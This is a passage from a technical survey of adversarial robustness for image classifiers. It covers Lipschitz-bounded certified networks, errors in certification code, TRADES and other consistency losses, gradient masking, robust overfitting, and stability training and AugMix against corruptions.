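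Chiron and colleagues note that dividing the scores by t has the same effect as multiplying L by 1/t. Rescaling a finished network leaves its certified radii unchanged, but using a different scale during training changes the function the network learns. They trained versions of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different fixed values of L:

| L | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, l2 budget 0.5 | CRA at 36/255 |
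|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 47.5% | 55.9% |
| 4 | 78.2% | 51.8% | 62.1% |
| 16 | 85.5% | 46.1% | 47.2% |
| 32 | 86.7% | 41.9% | 30.8% |
| 128 | 88.6% | 32.8% | 0.8% |

Raising L from 4 to 128 added ten points of clean accuracy and removed almost all of the certificates. Lowering it from 4 to 1 made all three figures worse, because the network could no longer fit the data well. With L = 128, the network classified nearly a third of the images correctly under AutoAttack at radius 0.5, but under 1% had certificates even at a much smaller radius, so the certificates probably missed most of the network's robustness.

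### Choosing the bound by calibration

Chiron and colleagues' method, Lipschitz Scaling Training (LiST), chooses L automatically by calibrating the network. In a calibrated network, about 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence are correct. Temperature scaling, a common way to calibrate a trained network, divides the network's scores by a number T fitted on held-out images. T is above 1 if the network is overconfident and below 1 if it is underconfident.

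After every epoch, LiST fits T and replaces L with L / T. For example, if L is 40 and T is 1.25, the new L is 32. On CIFAR-10, L settled near 35 whether it started at 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 10. Once L stops changing, LiST fixes it, adds the held-out images (a tenth of the training set) to the training data, and trains for 100 more epochs.

The resulting network had a clean accuracy of 86.6%, an accuracy of 43.3% under AutoAttack at 0.5 and a CRA of 34.5% at 36/255. Its calibration error, the average difference between confidence and accuracy, was 0.8 percentage points, compared with 4.7 for an ordinary network. With an offset of 3, clean accuracy fell to 76.9%, while accuracy under attack rose to 53.0%, CRA to 63.1% and calibration error to 1.2 points.

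LiST removes the need to search for a good L, but the user still has to choose the offset, and calibration does not produce the most robust network. The final L also depends on the data and the training set-up, and was 5.2 with only 1,000 training images. The CRA without an offset is uncertain because another experiment in the same paper, with the same L and the full training set, gives 25.8% instead of 34.5%.

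### Progress on CIFAR-10

Hu and colleagues compared LipNeXt with earlier networks trained without generated images. The Cayley, SOC and AOL networks are named after their layers, and LiResNet is a residual network that limits its Lipschitz constant with a penalty.

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | CRA at 36/255 | CRA at 72/255 | CRA at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
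| SOC (2021) | 27 million | 76.3% | 62.6% | 48.7% | 36.0% |
| AOL (2022) | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| LiResNet (2024) | 83 million | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |

In five years, CRA at the smallest radius rose by about 12 points and clean accuracy by about 10. The ranking of the networks depends on the radius. The AOL network has the lowest clean accuracy in the table but the highest CRA at 108/255. The larger LipNeXt is more accurate than the smaller one on clean images and at 36/255, but less accurate at the two larger radii.

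When Hu and colleagues enlarged LipNeXt further, clean accuracy kept rising but CRA fell. They attribute this to overfitting on a small dataset, and added images generated by a diffusion model to the training set. The added images raised the 256-million-parameter network's clean accuracy by 3.2 points and its CRA by 6.0, 9.2 and 11.6 points at the three radii. A 512-million-parameter version, also trained with generated images, reached a CRA of 81.7%, 68.6% and 55.8% at these radii. Its clean accuracy was 92.7%, about the same as that of the ordinary ResNet-18 that Chiron and colleagues trained without generated images.

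Generated images also narrowed the differences between layer types. In the same set-up with these images, seven earlier kinds of bounded network all had a CRA between 76.4% and 78.3% at 36/255. The Cayley layer reached 77.7%, up from 61.4% in the original, smaller network. Much of the apparent progress in layer design may therefore come from more data, larger networks and better training.

### ImageNet and the effect of size

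For ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for radii of 36/255 and 1. Each pair of columns below belongs to one target radius.

| Network | Generated images | Clean (for 36/255) | CRA at 36/255 | Clean (for 1) | CRA at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet, 51 million parameters | No | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet, 86 million | No | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
| BRONet, 86 million | Yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
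| LipNeXt, 1 billion | No | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion | No | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At the larger radius, LipNeXt's CRA is eight points higher than LiResNet's. At 36/255, the largest LipNeXt is only half a point ahead of the BRONet trained with generated images, although it has more than 20 times as many parameters. Its clean accuracy is nearly five points higher. Doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters added about one point to each figure.

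Hu and colleagues studied network size more closely on 400 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, at a radius of 1. Widening a 32-layer network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and CRA from 22.9% to 30.0%. Each doubling of the width added three to four points of CRA and roughly quadrupled the number of parameters.

Extra depth helped less. At a width of 2,048, going from 8 to 32 layers raised CRA from 22.4% to 26.2%, but 128 layers reached only 26.8%. Among networks with a billion parameters, the best CRA was 30.0%, at 32 layers, and the other depths gave 28.6% to 29.6%. These small differences may not be reliable, because the paper reports two CRAs for the network with 128 layers and a width of 2,048: 26.8% in one comparison and 28.9% in another.

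### How small are these radii?

An l2 radius of 36/255 allows an attacker to change one pixel value by 36 brightness levels out of 255, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.65 of a level each. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the same radius allows an equal change to every value of about a tenth of a level, and a radius of 1 allows about two thirds of a level.

The usual l-infinity budget on CIFAR-10, 8/255, allows changes of l2 length up to 1.74, about 12 times the certified radius of 36/255. An l2 certificate at 36/255 therefore covers l-infinity attacks only up to 0.65/255. However, a guarantee for the l-infinity budget of 8/255 would not cover a change of 36 levels in a single value.

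LipNeXt's 73.2%, a proved lower bound at 36/255, is therefore hard to compare with the 75.28% that the best adversarially trained network achieves under AutoAttack at 8/255. Tsuzuku and colleagues had the same problem on MNIST. Their median l2 radius of 1.02 guaranteed a radius of only 0.036 in l-infinity, while a slower method designed for l-infinity had certified more than 94% of images at 0.1 with the same architecture.

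Chiron and colleagues' experiments allow a fairer comparison because they use the same norm, budget and attack. Under AutoAttack with an l2 budget of 0.5, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 had 61.9% accuracy, compared with 53.0% for LiST with an offset of 3. On clean images, the figures were 87.0% and 76.9%. Adversarial training did better on both measures in this test, but it provided no certificates.

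### Certificates for image segmentation

A semantic segmentation network assigns each pixel a class, such as road, car or pedestrian. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), Massena, Friedrich and colleagues built a Lipschitz-bounded version of DeepLabV3, a convolutional segmentation network, and computed how many pixels an attacker could change at once.

Each pixel has its own certified radius, but the attacker has one budget, ε, for the whole image. In l2, the squared radii of the changed pixels cannot add up to more than ε². To find the worst case, one sorts the pixels by radius and adds up the squares from the smallest up, until the next one would exceed ε². If three pixels have radii of 0.03, 0.04 and 0.12 and ε is 0.1, the first two squares add up to 0.0025, which is within the limit of 0.01. The third would bring the total to 0.0169, so at most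 two pixels can change.

On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, the network had a certified pixel accuracy of 81.8% at ε = 0.1. Prediction and certification together took about 0.1 seconds per image. A certificate based on randomised smoothing reached 83.1% with another network, but took 62 seconds. At ε = 0.17, the bounded network reached 77.3% and smoothing reached 84.8%.

These radii are even smaller relative to the image than those for classification. A change of length 0.1, spread evenly over a colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, moves each value by about 0.014 of a brightness level. The guarantee was also weak in a medical test, where the network marked polyps in images from inside the bowel. At ε = 0.1, Massena and colleagues could guarantee only that it would miss at most 61% of the polyp pixels.

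### Errors in certification code

A certificate is only valid if the program that computes it is correct. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three exploitable faults in the published code for GloRo:

- A bug in power iteration produced Lipschitz constants that were far too small for layers with small weights.
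- The code certified any input for which all the scores were equal, at any radius, although the slightest change could break the tie.
- Rounding turned the Lipschitz constants of networks with very small weights into zero.

To exploit the first fault, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer while doubling those in the last. The two changes cancel out, so the network was no more robust than before. The code still reported a CRA of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the test images the code had certified.

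Even without these bugs, power iteration can underestimate the spectral norm. Tobler and colleagues therefore used Gram iteration, which repeatedly replaces a matrix M with MᵀM, squaring the spectral norm each time. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, so after k steps, the 2ᵏ-th root of the Frobenius norm is an upper bound on the original spectral norm. For example, diag(2, 0.5) has a spectral norm of 2 and a Frobenius norm of 2.06. One step gives diag(4, 0.25), and the square root of its Frobenius norm is 2.002. After two steps, the fourth root is 2.000004.

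The new certifier is written in Dafny, a programming language that checks mathematical proofs about code, and uses exact fractions to avoid rounding. On an MNIST network that had not been manipulated, it certified 95.74% of test images at a radius of 0.3, while GloRo's code certified 95.76%. On CIFAR-10, CRA at a radius of 0.141 was 35.95%, 0.22 points lower than with GloRo's code. The faults that mattered greatly for manipulated networks therefore barely changed the results for these ordinary ones.

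### Rounding inside the network

The verified certifier's guarantee still depended on the network itself computing exactly. Real networks round after every operation, and no Lipschitz constant can account for this, because rounding can change a score by a fixed amount however close two inputs are.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) found false certificates from the verified certifier on the three image networks that Tobler and colleagues used. For normally trained networks, false certificates occurred only at radii of about two millionths or less. A search among ordinary 8-bit images at the standard radii found none.

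An attacker who controls the weights can make the problem much worse. Murray added one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, the two changes almost cancel, but in practice the large numbers cause large rounding errors. The network kept 98.33% accuracy, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found another image within the radius that the network classified differently. The same manipulation on CIFAR-10 produced 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of those issued.

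The repair calculates how far rounding could shift the margin, at the image and anywhere within the radius, and requires that much extra margin. This rejected every false certificate Murray had found. On MNIST, it lowered CRA only from 95.40% to 95.17%. On CIFAR-10, CRA fell from 35.95% to 16.96%, or to 27.52% when Murray used a more precise run of the network to measure part of the rounding error. A network with the same architecture lost less than one point on handwritten characters. Murray attributes the difference mainly to the size of CIFAR-10 inputs relative to the certified radius.

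Murray also made Gram iteration practical for larger layers by running it in 64-bit arithmetic and adding a bound on the rounding error. For the CIFAR-10 network, this took 19.5 seconds instead of tens of hours. When the network used 16-bit arithmetic, however, the corrected method certified no images. LipNeXt trains in a 16-bit format, and its published CRA figures were calculated as if arithmetic were exact, so it is unclear how many of its certificates would remain after the same correction.

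## Does matching predictions on clean and attacked inputs help?

Unlike a built-in Lipschitz bound, a consistency loss places no restrictions on the layers, but it also gives no certificate. When the loss is used against attacks, training searches for a small change to the input that alters the prediction, then penalises the difference. TRADES, the best-known loss of this kind, reaches about 53% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at a budget of about 8/255, roughly two points more than adversarial training in a like-for-like comparison. These losses are also prone to gradient masking. One appeared to give 27.9% robust accuracy on ImageNet, but a longer attack reduced this to 0.6%.

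### Virtual adversarial training

An ordinary attack raises the loss, so it needs the true label. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, instead looked for the change that most alters the model's own prediction. If p(x) is the predicted distribution for an image x, the penalty is

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL(p(x), p(x + δ)),

with δ measured in the l2 norm. Training adds the average of this penalty to the ordinary loss. The penalty contains no label, so unlabelled images can contribute to it too.

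The search cannot begin with a plain gradient step. At δ = 0 the two predictions are equal and the KL divergence is at its minimum, so its gradient is zero. For small changes the divergence is approximately ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to δ. The worst direction is therefore the one that H stretches most, and power iteration can find it:

1. Draw a random direction d of length 1.
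2. Move the image a tiny distance along d and compute the gradient of the KL divergence there. This gradient points approximately along Hd.
3. Rescale the gradient to length 1 and use it as the new d.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 if necessary, then set δ = ε × d.

Suppose H = diag(4, 1), ε = 0.1 and the random direction d is (0.6, 0.8). A change of size ε along d gives a divergence of 0.0104. One round changes d to (0.95, 0.32) and raises the divergence to 0.0185, close to the maximum of 0.02.

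One round was also enough in practice. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) reports that the error on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels was 14.18% with one round, 14.19% with two and 14.25% with four. With one round, each update takes three backward passes.

The method was mainly meant to improve accuracy on new data, and changing inputs in the worst direction did this clearly better than changing them in a random one. With a smaller network and the same 4,000 labels, the error was 14.87% with the virtual adversarial penalty and 18.56% with random directions. On MNIST with all labels, the error fell from 1.11% without a penalty to 0.84% with random directions and 0.64% with the worst one. Random directions also make the training gradient noisier, so Miyato and colleagues averaged nine of them per update, but the results were still worse than with the worst direction.

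The robustness tests used only changes found by the same method as in training. The trained network made far fewer errors on inputs changed this way than an ordinary network did, but these tests don't show how it would perform against PGD.

### How TRADES splits the robust error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, arrived at a similar penalty from a different starting point. An image counts towards the robust error if some change within the budget leads to a wrong prediction. Either the network already misclassifies the clean image, or it classifies the image correctly but the decision boundary lies within reach of the attack. No image can do both, so

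robust error = natural error + boundary error.

The main TRADES network, for example, misclassified 15.1% of clean CIFAR-10 images, and PGD flipped another 28.3%. The measured robust error was therefore 43.4%.

Gradient descent cannot minimise a count of errors directly, so Zhang and colleagues replaced both terms with upper bounds. With two classes, the sign of a single score f(x) determines the class.

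1. A correctly classified image adds to the boundary error if some allowed input x′ has a score of the opposite sign, or of zero. The product f(x) × f(x′) is then zero or negative.
2. The hinge function φ(a) = max(1 − a, 0) is at least 1 whenever a is zero or negative.
3. The boundary error is therefore at most the average, over images, of the largest value of φ(f(x) × f(x′) / λ), for any positive λ.
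4. If y is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, the natural error is likewise at most the average of φ(y × f(x)).

With λ = 1, f(x) = 2 and a worst nearby score of −0.5, the product is −1 and the penalty is 2. If the worst nearby score is 0.4, the prediction is safe, but the penalty is still 0.2 because the boundary is close.

Zhang and colleagues' theorem is sharper than this sketch. It bounds how far the robust error exceeds the smallest possible natural error, and they proved that no tighter bound of this form holds for all data distributions. The theorem covers only two classes. For more classes they used the same idea as a heuristic, and the usual version of the loss is

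loss(x) + β × max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL(p(x), p(x + δ)),

where β, which equals 1/λ, sets the weight of the penalty. PGD approximates the maximum, starting from a slightly noisy copy of the image because the gradient at the image itself is zero.

Suppose a network predicts (0.7, 0.3) on a clean image and (0.4, 0.6) on the attacked one. The KL divergence is

0.7 × log(0.7/0.4) + 0.3 × log(0.3/0.6) = 0.39 − 0.21 = 0.18,

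and with a weight of 6 it adds 1.10 to the loss. If the first class is correct, the ordinary loss adds 0.36, for a total of 1.46. Adversarial training would use only the loss on the attacked image, which is 0.92. If the second class is correct, the "attack" has in fact repaired the prediction, but the penalty is still 1.10 because it ignores the label.

### The weight of the penalty

Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 with different weights on the prediction-matching term, and attacked each with 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.031, just under 8/255.

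| Weight β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 increased accuracy under attack by 18 points and lowered clean accuracy by about four, while raising it from 3 to 5 gained only one point under attack and lost two on clean inputs. On MNIST, where the task is easier, raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point. Zhang and colleagues also constructed an example in which the trade-off between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack is unavoidable.

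With a larger network and a weight of 6, TRADES reached 84.9% accuracy on clean images and 56.6% under 20 steps of PGD. Accuracy fell only to 56.4% with a thousand steps. Croce and Hein later measured 53.1% for this network under AutoAttack, so the original test had overestimated its robustness by about three points.

The same comparison included two penalties that do not search for a worst-case perturbation. Under PGD, a network trained to give matching outputs under random noise had 0.15% accuracy, and one trained with Ross and Doshi-Velez's input-gradient penalty had 0%. Ross and Doshi-Velez's experiments had left open whether their penalty protects against PGD.

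Zhang and colleagues measured 47.0% accuracy for adversarial training under PGD, almost ten points below TRADES. Most of that gap came from differences in training. In *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, Tack, Yu and colleagues (2021) trained both methods on the same architecture with the same settings and kept the best version from each run. Under AutoAttack, TRADES reached 53.0% and adversarial training 51.2%. TRADES was less accurate on clean images, at 84.3% against 87.6%.

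### The collapse of adversarial logit pairing

A year before TRADES, *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) proposed matching the scores themselves. Adversarial training labels a clean image and its attacked copy as the same class, but does not indicate that they are more alike than any other two images of that class. Logit pairing adds this information by penalising the squared distance between their scores. The network also trains on the ordinary loss for both images.

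On ImageNet, logit pairing kept 27.9% accuracy at a budget of 16/255, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training. The attacks took at most ten steps and were targeted, meaning that each was designed to make the model predict a particular wrong class.

In another experiment, Kannan and colleagues penalised differences between the scores of randomly paired clean images, which usually came from different classes. There is no reason for a cat and a lorry to have the same scores, yet this penalty also seemed to give high robustness on MNIST and SVHN, a result that could have raised doubts. They suspected that the penalty worked by making the scores smaller, and found that penalising the size of the scores directly did even better on MNIST.

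Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the ImageNet models that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced its target class on 98.6% of images. An untargeted attack, which succeeds with any wrong class, lowered accuracy to 0.1%.

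After training, the loss around the images was often lower and bumpier than in an ordinary network. Gradient descent therefore took longer to find a harmful change, but such changes still existed.

Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but replied that their published figures came from other models, which they had not released. The 27.9% and 0.6% figures therefore come from different networks, and comparing them does not prove that the original models were equally weak. It does show that the method can produce a network that resists short attacks but has almost no robustness.

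Engstrom and colleagues pointed to two differences from standard adversarial training that may have contributed to logit pairing's lack of robustness. Logit pairing kept a loss on clean images, and it trained against targeted attacks instead of the changes that raise the loss most. TRADES also keeps a loss on clean images, but it searches for the changes that most increase the disagreement between clean and attacked predictions, then trains the model to reduce that disagreement.

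### When TRADES masks gradients

In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024), Li, Liang and colleagues looked for the same fault in TRADES because it resembles logit pairing. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 that differed only in their random seed, with a weight of 3 on the matching term. One normal run had 24.4% accuracy under ten steps of PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack. Another had 28.7% under PGD but only 10.4% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack's random search caused most of that drop, reducing accuracy to 12.2% on its own. Random search uses no gradients, and it is a standard sign of gradient masking when such an attack beats a gradient-based one like PGD.

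Li and colleagues counted a run as masked if its accuracy under PGD was at least eight points higher than under the random search. With a learning rate of 0.1, they found this many masked runs out of ten:

| Weight β | Batches of 128 | Batches of 256 | Batches of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Masking was more common with small weights, small batches and high learning rates. With a weight of 3 and batches of 128, lowering the learning rate from 0.05 to 0.01 reduced the number of cases from ten to zero. Masking also varied by dataset. On CIFAR-10, with batches of 256, it appeared in one of six runs at a weight of 1 and in none at 3 or 6. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, it appeared in all three runs at a weight of 3. The original CIFAR-10 result used a weight of 6, so masking was fairly unlikely, which fits the modest drop under AutoAttack.

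During masked training, the network sometimes classified attacked training images more accurately than clean ones. An attack should not improve accuracy, so the network had probably learned to exploit the particular changes that its training attack produced. When masking began, the gradient of the KL term, which matches clean and attacked predictions, spiked suddenly while the gradient of the ordinary loss stayed steady. This suggests that the KL term caused the problem.

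Accuracy under PGD gives little warning of this, so Li and colleagues tracked whether the attack had finished its work. For an l-infinity budget, they computed

ε × ‖g‖₁ − δ · g,

where δ is the change that PGD found and g is the gradient of the loss at the attacked image. This is the further rise in the loss that a linear prediction still promises within the budget. With ε = 0.1 and g = (2, −1), the change (0.1, −0.1) gives 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, so nothing remains to gain. The change (0.1, 0.05) gives 0.3 − 0.15 = 0.15, because the second pixel has moved the wrong way. A high average means that PGD is getting lost on a jagged surface.

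Some runs recovered without help, apparently after a difficult batch caused a large update that moved the weights out of the jagged region. The remedy imitates this by adding Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of an epoch whenever the measure exceeded a threshold at the end of the previous one. It also never selects a version of the network whose measure is above the threshold.

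| CIFAR-100 runs, weight 3 | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 53.4% | 24.4% | 20.1% |
| Masked | 54.2% | 27.6% | 12.9% |
| Same seeds as the masked runs, with the remedy | 52.9% | 24.5% | 20.0% |

The remedy restored robustness to the level of a normal run but lowered clean accuracy by about one point. A higher weight or larger batches would often prevent the problem, but a higher weight also lowers clean accuracy.

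Despite these findings, TRADES is still used in the strongest CIFAR-10 models. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) combined it with millions of generated images, used a weight of 5, and reached 70.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. The network with the best listed result, 75.28%, builds on the same method. The loss has hardly changed, so most of the improvement over the original 53% comes from extra data and larger networks.

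### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training and TRADES share another weakness, called robust overfitting. Partway through training, usually after the first cut in the learning rate, robust accuracy starts to fall on test images while it keeps rising on training images. In Tack and colleagues' experiments, a TRADES network's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 53.0% at its best to 46.2% at the end of training. The usual precaution is to save the network after every epoch and keep the version that does best on held-out images.

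Tack and colleagues tried to prevent the decline with a second kind of consistency. They made two randomly altered copies of each image, using crops, flips, colour changes and blanked-out squares, and attacked each copy separately. They then added a loss equal to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two predictions, which is the average KL divergence of each prediction from their mean. Adversarially trained networks tend to have low confidence, so Tack and colleagues first sharpened the predictions by doubling the scores, which turns (0.7, 0.3) into (0.84, 0.16).

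In 77% of successful attacks, the network predicted whichever wrong class it had ranked highest on the clean image. The outcome of an attack therefore contains information about which classes an image resembles. Cropping the image should not change those resemblances, which is a reason to train the network so that attacks on two different crops produce the same mistake.

The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with and without the new method.

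| Network and training | End of training | End, with consistency | Best version | Best, with consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, adversarial | 40.4% | 48.6% | 47.6% | 49.1% |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 46.3% | 47.7% | 49.3% | 49.0% |
| WideResNet, adversarial | 45.6% | 52.4% | 51.2% | 54.1% |
| WideResNet, TRADES | 46.2% | 51.9% | 53.0% | 53.1% |

The method removed most of the late decline. For anyone who already keeps the best version of the model, the gain was only one to three points with adversarial training and almost nothing with TRADES. Clean accuracy at the end of training rose by one to four points in all four cases.

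Most of the benefit came from the image alterations. For the adversarially trained ResNet-18, accuracy at the end of training under 100 steps of PGD was 44.9% with simple crops and flips. The wider set of alterations raised it to 55.2%, and the consistency loss added another 1.2 points. Matching predictions on the two altered copies without attacking them lowered accuracy to 53.1%, so the consistency loss helped only when it compared attacked images.

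Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Alleviating Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training With Consistency Regularization*, took the target from a second network, the teacher. It has the same architecture as the network in training, and its weights are a running average of that network's weights:

teacher ← 0.999 × teacher + 0.001 × current weights.

The loss penalises the squared difference between the current network's prediction on the attacked image and the teacher's prediction on the clean one. It starts only at the first cut in the learning rate, when overfitting sets in. Starting it in the first epoch lowered clean accuracy by four points and robust accuracy by one.

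On CIFAR-10, the teacher raised a ResNet-18's best accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.0% to 50.8% with adversarial training and from 49.6% to 51.2% with TRADES, while clean accuracy hardly changed. It also reduced the final gap between robust accuracy on training and test images from 42 points to 17 with adversarial training and from 26 to 16 with TRADES. In the same set-up, the method of Tack and colleagues reached 49.2% under AutoAttack with adversarial training and 49.3% with TRADES.

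The averaging contributed little. When the current network served as its own teacher, the gap was just as small, and robust accuracy rose more slowly at first but reached a similar level. The squared difference worked slightly better than the KL divergence, possibly because it discourages overconfident predictions more strongly.

One comparison result suggests that masking also occurs beyond the datasets that Li and colleagues studied. On SVHN, the TRADES network had 60.6% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD but 43.2% under AutoAttack. The teacher raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 50.7% but left accuracy under PGD almost unchanged, so testing with PGD alone would have missed the improvement.

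### Matching features

TRADES has been difficult to use on ImageNet. Wu, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *THAT*, could not get it to converge even after searching for suitable settings. They then tried adversarial training with an added KL penalty between clean and attacked predictions. Clean accuracy rose from 57.6% to 71.1%, but accuracy under 1,000 steps of PGD dropped from 42.1% to zero. Accuracy under ten steps was 14.1%, so a short attack would again have overstated robustness.

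Wu and colleagues attribute the problem to the many classes that an image plainly does not belong to. Suppose the clean prediction gives the top class a probability of 0.9 and each of the other 999 about 0.0001. If the attacked prediction gives the top class 0.999 and each of the others about 0.000001, the network's confidence in the same answer has risen. Yet the KL divergence is 0.37, twice as large as in the earlier example where the prediction flipped. But predictions of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.999, 0.001) over just two classes give the same divergence, so the number of classes cannot be the whole explanation.

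Their method, Two Head Adversarial Training (THAT), compares features instead, which are the internal numbers that a network computes before its class scores. A fixed network, trained beforehand on clean images without labels, turns each clean image into a list v of 128 numbers. The network in training has one output for classes and another that produces a similar list, u, for the attacked image. Both lists have length 1, so their product u · v measures how well they align. The added loss is

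−log [ exp(u · v / τ) / (exp(u · v / τ) + sum over other images of exp(u · v′ / τ)) ],

where v′ stands for the features of other clean images and τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between them. With τ = 0.2 and a single other image, alignments of 0.8 with the right image and 0.2 with the other give a loss of 0.05. If the attack makes both alignments 0.5, the loss is 0.69. The attacked image therefore has to stay closer to its own clean version than to other images, of which the main experiments used 32,768.

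| ResNet-152 on ImageNet, budget 16/255 | Clean | PGD, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 57.6% | 42.1% |
| THAT without feature matching | 58.9% | 42.8% |
| THAT | 60.4% | 44.2% |

Feature matching accounts for about 1.5 points of the gain on each measure, and a change to the classification loss accounts for most of the rest. The PGD attack targeted a random wrong class, which is easier to withstand than an attack that accepts any error. A separate experiment used a faster form of adversarial training, a budget of 4/255 and untargeted attacks. In that experiment, THAT gained 2.3 points under 100 steps of PGD. Neither test included AutoAttack, but the results under the thousand-step attack rule out the kind of collapse that the KL penalty suffered.

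Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, used feature matching without a classification loss. CLIP is a pair of networks trained to match images with their captions, and many systems that answer questions about pictures use its image network, or encoder, as their first stage. Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the encoder to minimise

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖new features(x + δ) − original features(x)‖².

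The original encoder stays fixed, so the new one cannot reduce the loss by giving every image the same features. The allowed perturbations include leaving the image unchanged, so the loss also limits how far the features of clean images can drift from the original ones. A system built on CLIP can therefore switch to the new encoder without retraining its other parts. The fine-tuning also needs no labels.

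## Do consistency losses help with noise and common corruptions?

A consistency loss can also compare an image with randomly altered copies of it, without searching for the worst change. Training this way makes classifiers more accurate on noisy, blurred or compressed images, but most of the improvement comes from the varied images, and the loss itself adds only a few points. AugMix, the best-known example, cut the error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 26.9% to 11.2%, and the loss accounted for about two points of that reduction. Networks trained this way still fail under adversarial attack. Large models trained on images from the web already handle the usual corruptions fairly well, and it is unclear how much a consistency loss would improve them.

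### Stability training

Ordinary image processing can change a prediction even when a person sees no difference. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, give the example of two neighbouring video frames of a fox. The frames look the same, but a classifier gave "fox" a probability of 27% in one and 63% in the other. Stability training minimises

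loss(x) + α × D(x, x′),

where x′ is a copy of the image with independent Gaussian noise added to every pixel, D measures how much the two outputs differ, and α sets the weight of this term. For classifiers, D is the cross-entropy between the two predictions, which equals their KL divergence plus the uncertainty of the clean prediction. If the network predicts (0.9, 0.1) on the clean image and (0.8, 0.2) on the noisy one, D is 0.36, of which the KL divergence is only 0.04. The loss therefore also rewards confident predictions.

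The noisy copy appears only in D. Zheng and colleagues kept it out of the ordinary loss, which uses only the clean image, because training directly on noisy images made the network underfit. In a task that ranked images by similarity, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 lowered the score from 7,312 to 6,300, and noise of 0.2 lowered it to 5,065. To save computation, they trained the network normally and then applied stability training only to its last layers.

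Adding the stability term changed accuracy on clean ImageNet images only from 77.8% to 77.9%. Accuracy rose from 75.1% to 75.7% at JPEG quality 50, and from 61.1% to 67.9% at quality 10, where compression damage is severe. The stability term used only Gaussian noise, so the benefit carried over to a different kind of damage. The ranking score rose by 74 on compressed images but by only 12 on images shrunk to a small thumbnail.

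Data augmentation, the obvious alternative to a consistency loss, trains the network directly on altered copies that keep the original's label. In *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*, Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019) compared it with stability training, which uses a consistency loss, on 200 ImageNet classes. With Gaussian noise, augmentation did better near one noise level and worse elsewhere, and poor settings badly damaged its accuracy on clean images. When they trained on resized images and tested on compressed ones, even the best augmented network was nearly 10% less accurate than the network they had started from, while stability training did no harm. They picked the best and worst settings on the test images, so the wide spread of augmentation's results is more informative than its best results.

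In stability training, Gaussian noise was the best training distortion against every noise-like distortion in the study, including compression and resizing, but it did not noticeably help with rotations or shifted crops. For those, Laermann and colleagues trained on the geometric changes themselves. They also averaged the KL divergence in both directions, because a rotated image has no obvious clean reference.

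### How AugMix alters an image

AugMix uses a much wider range of alterations than noise. Hendrycks and colleagues build each altered copy in four steps:

1. Pick one to three random operations, such as rotating, shifting or reducing the number of colour levels, and apply them to the image one after another.
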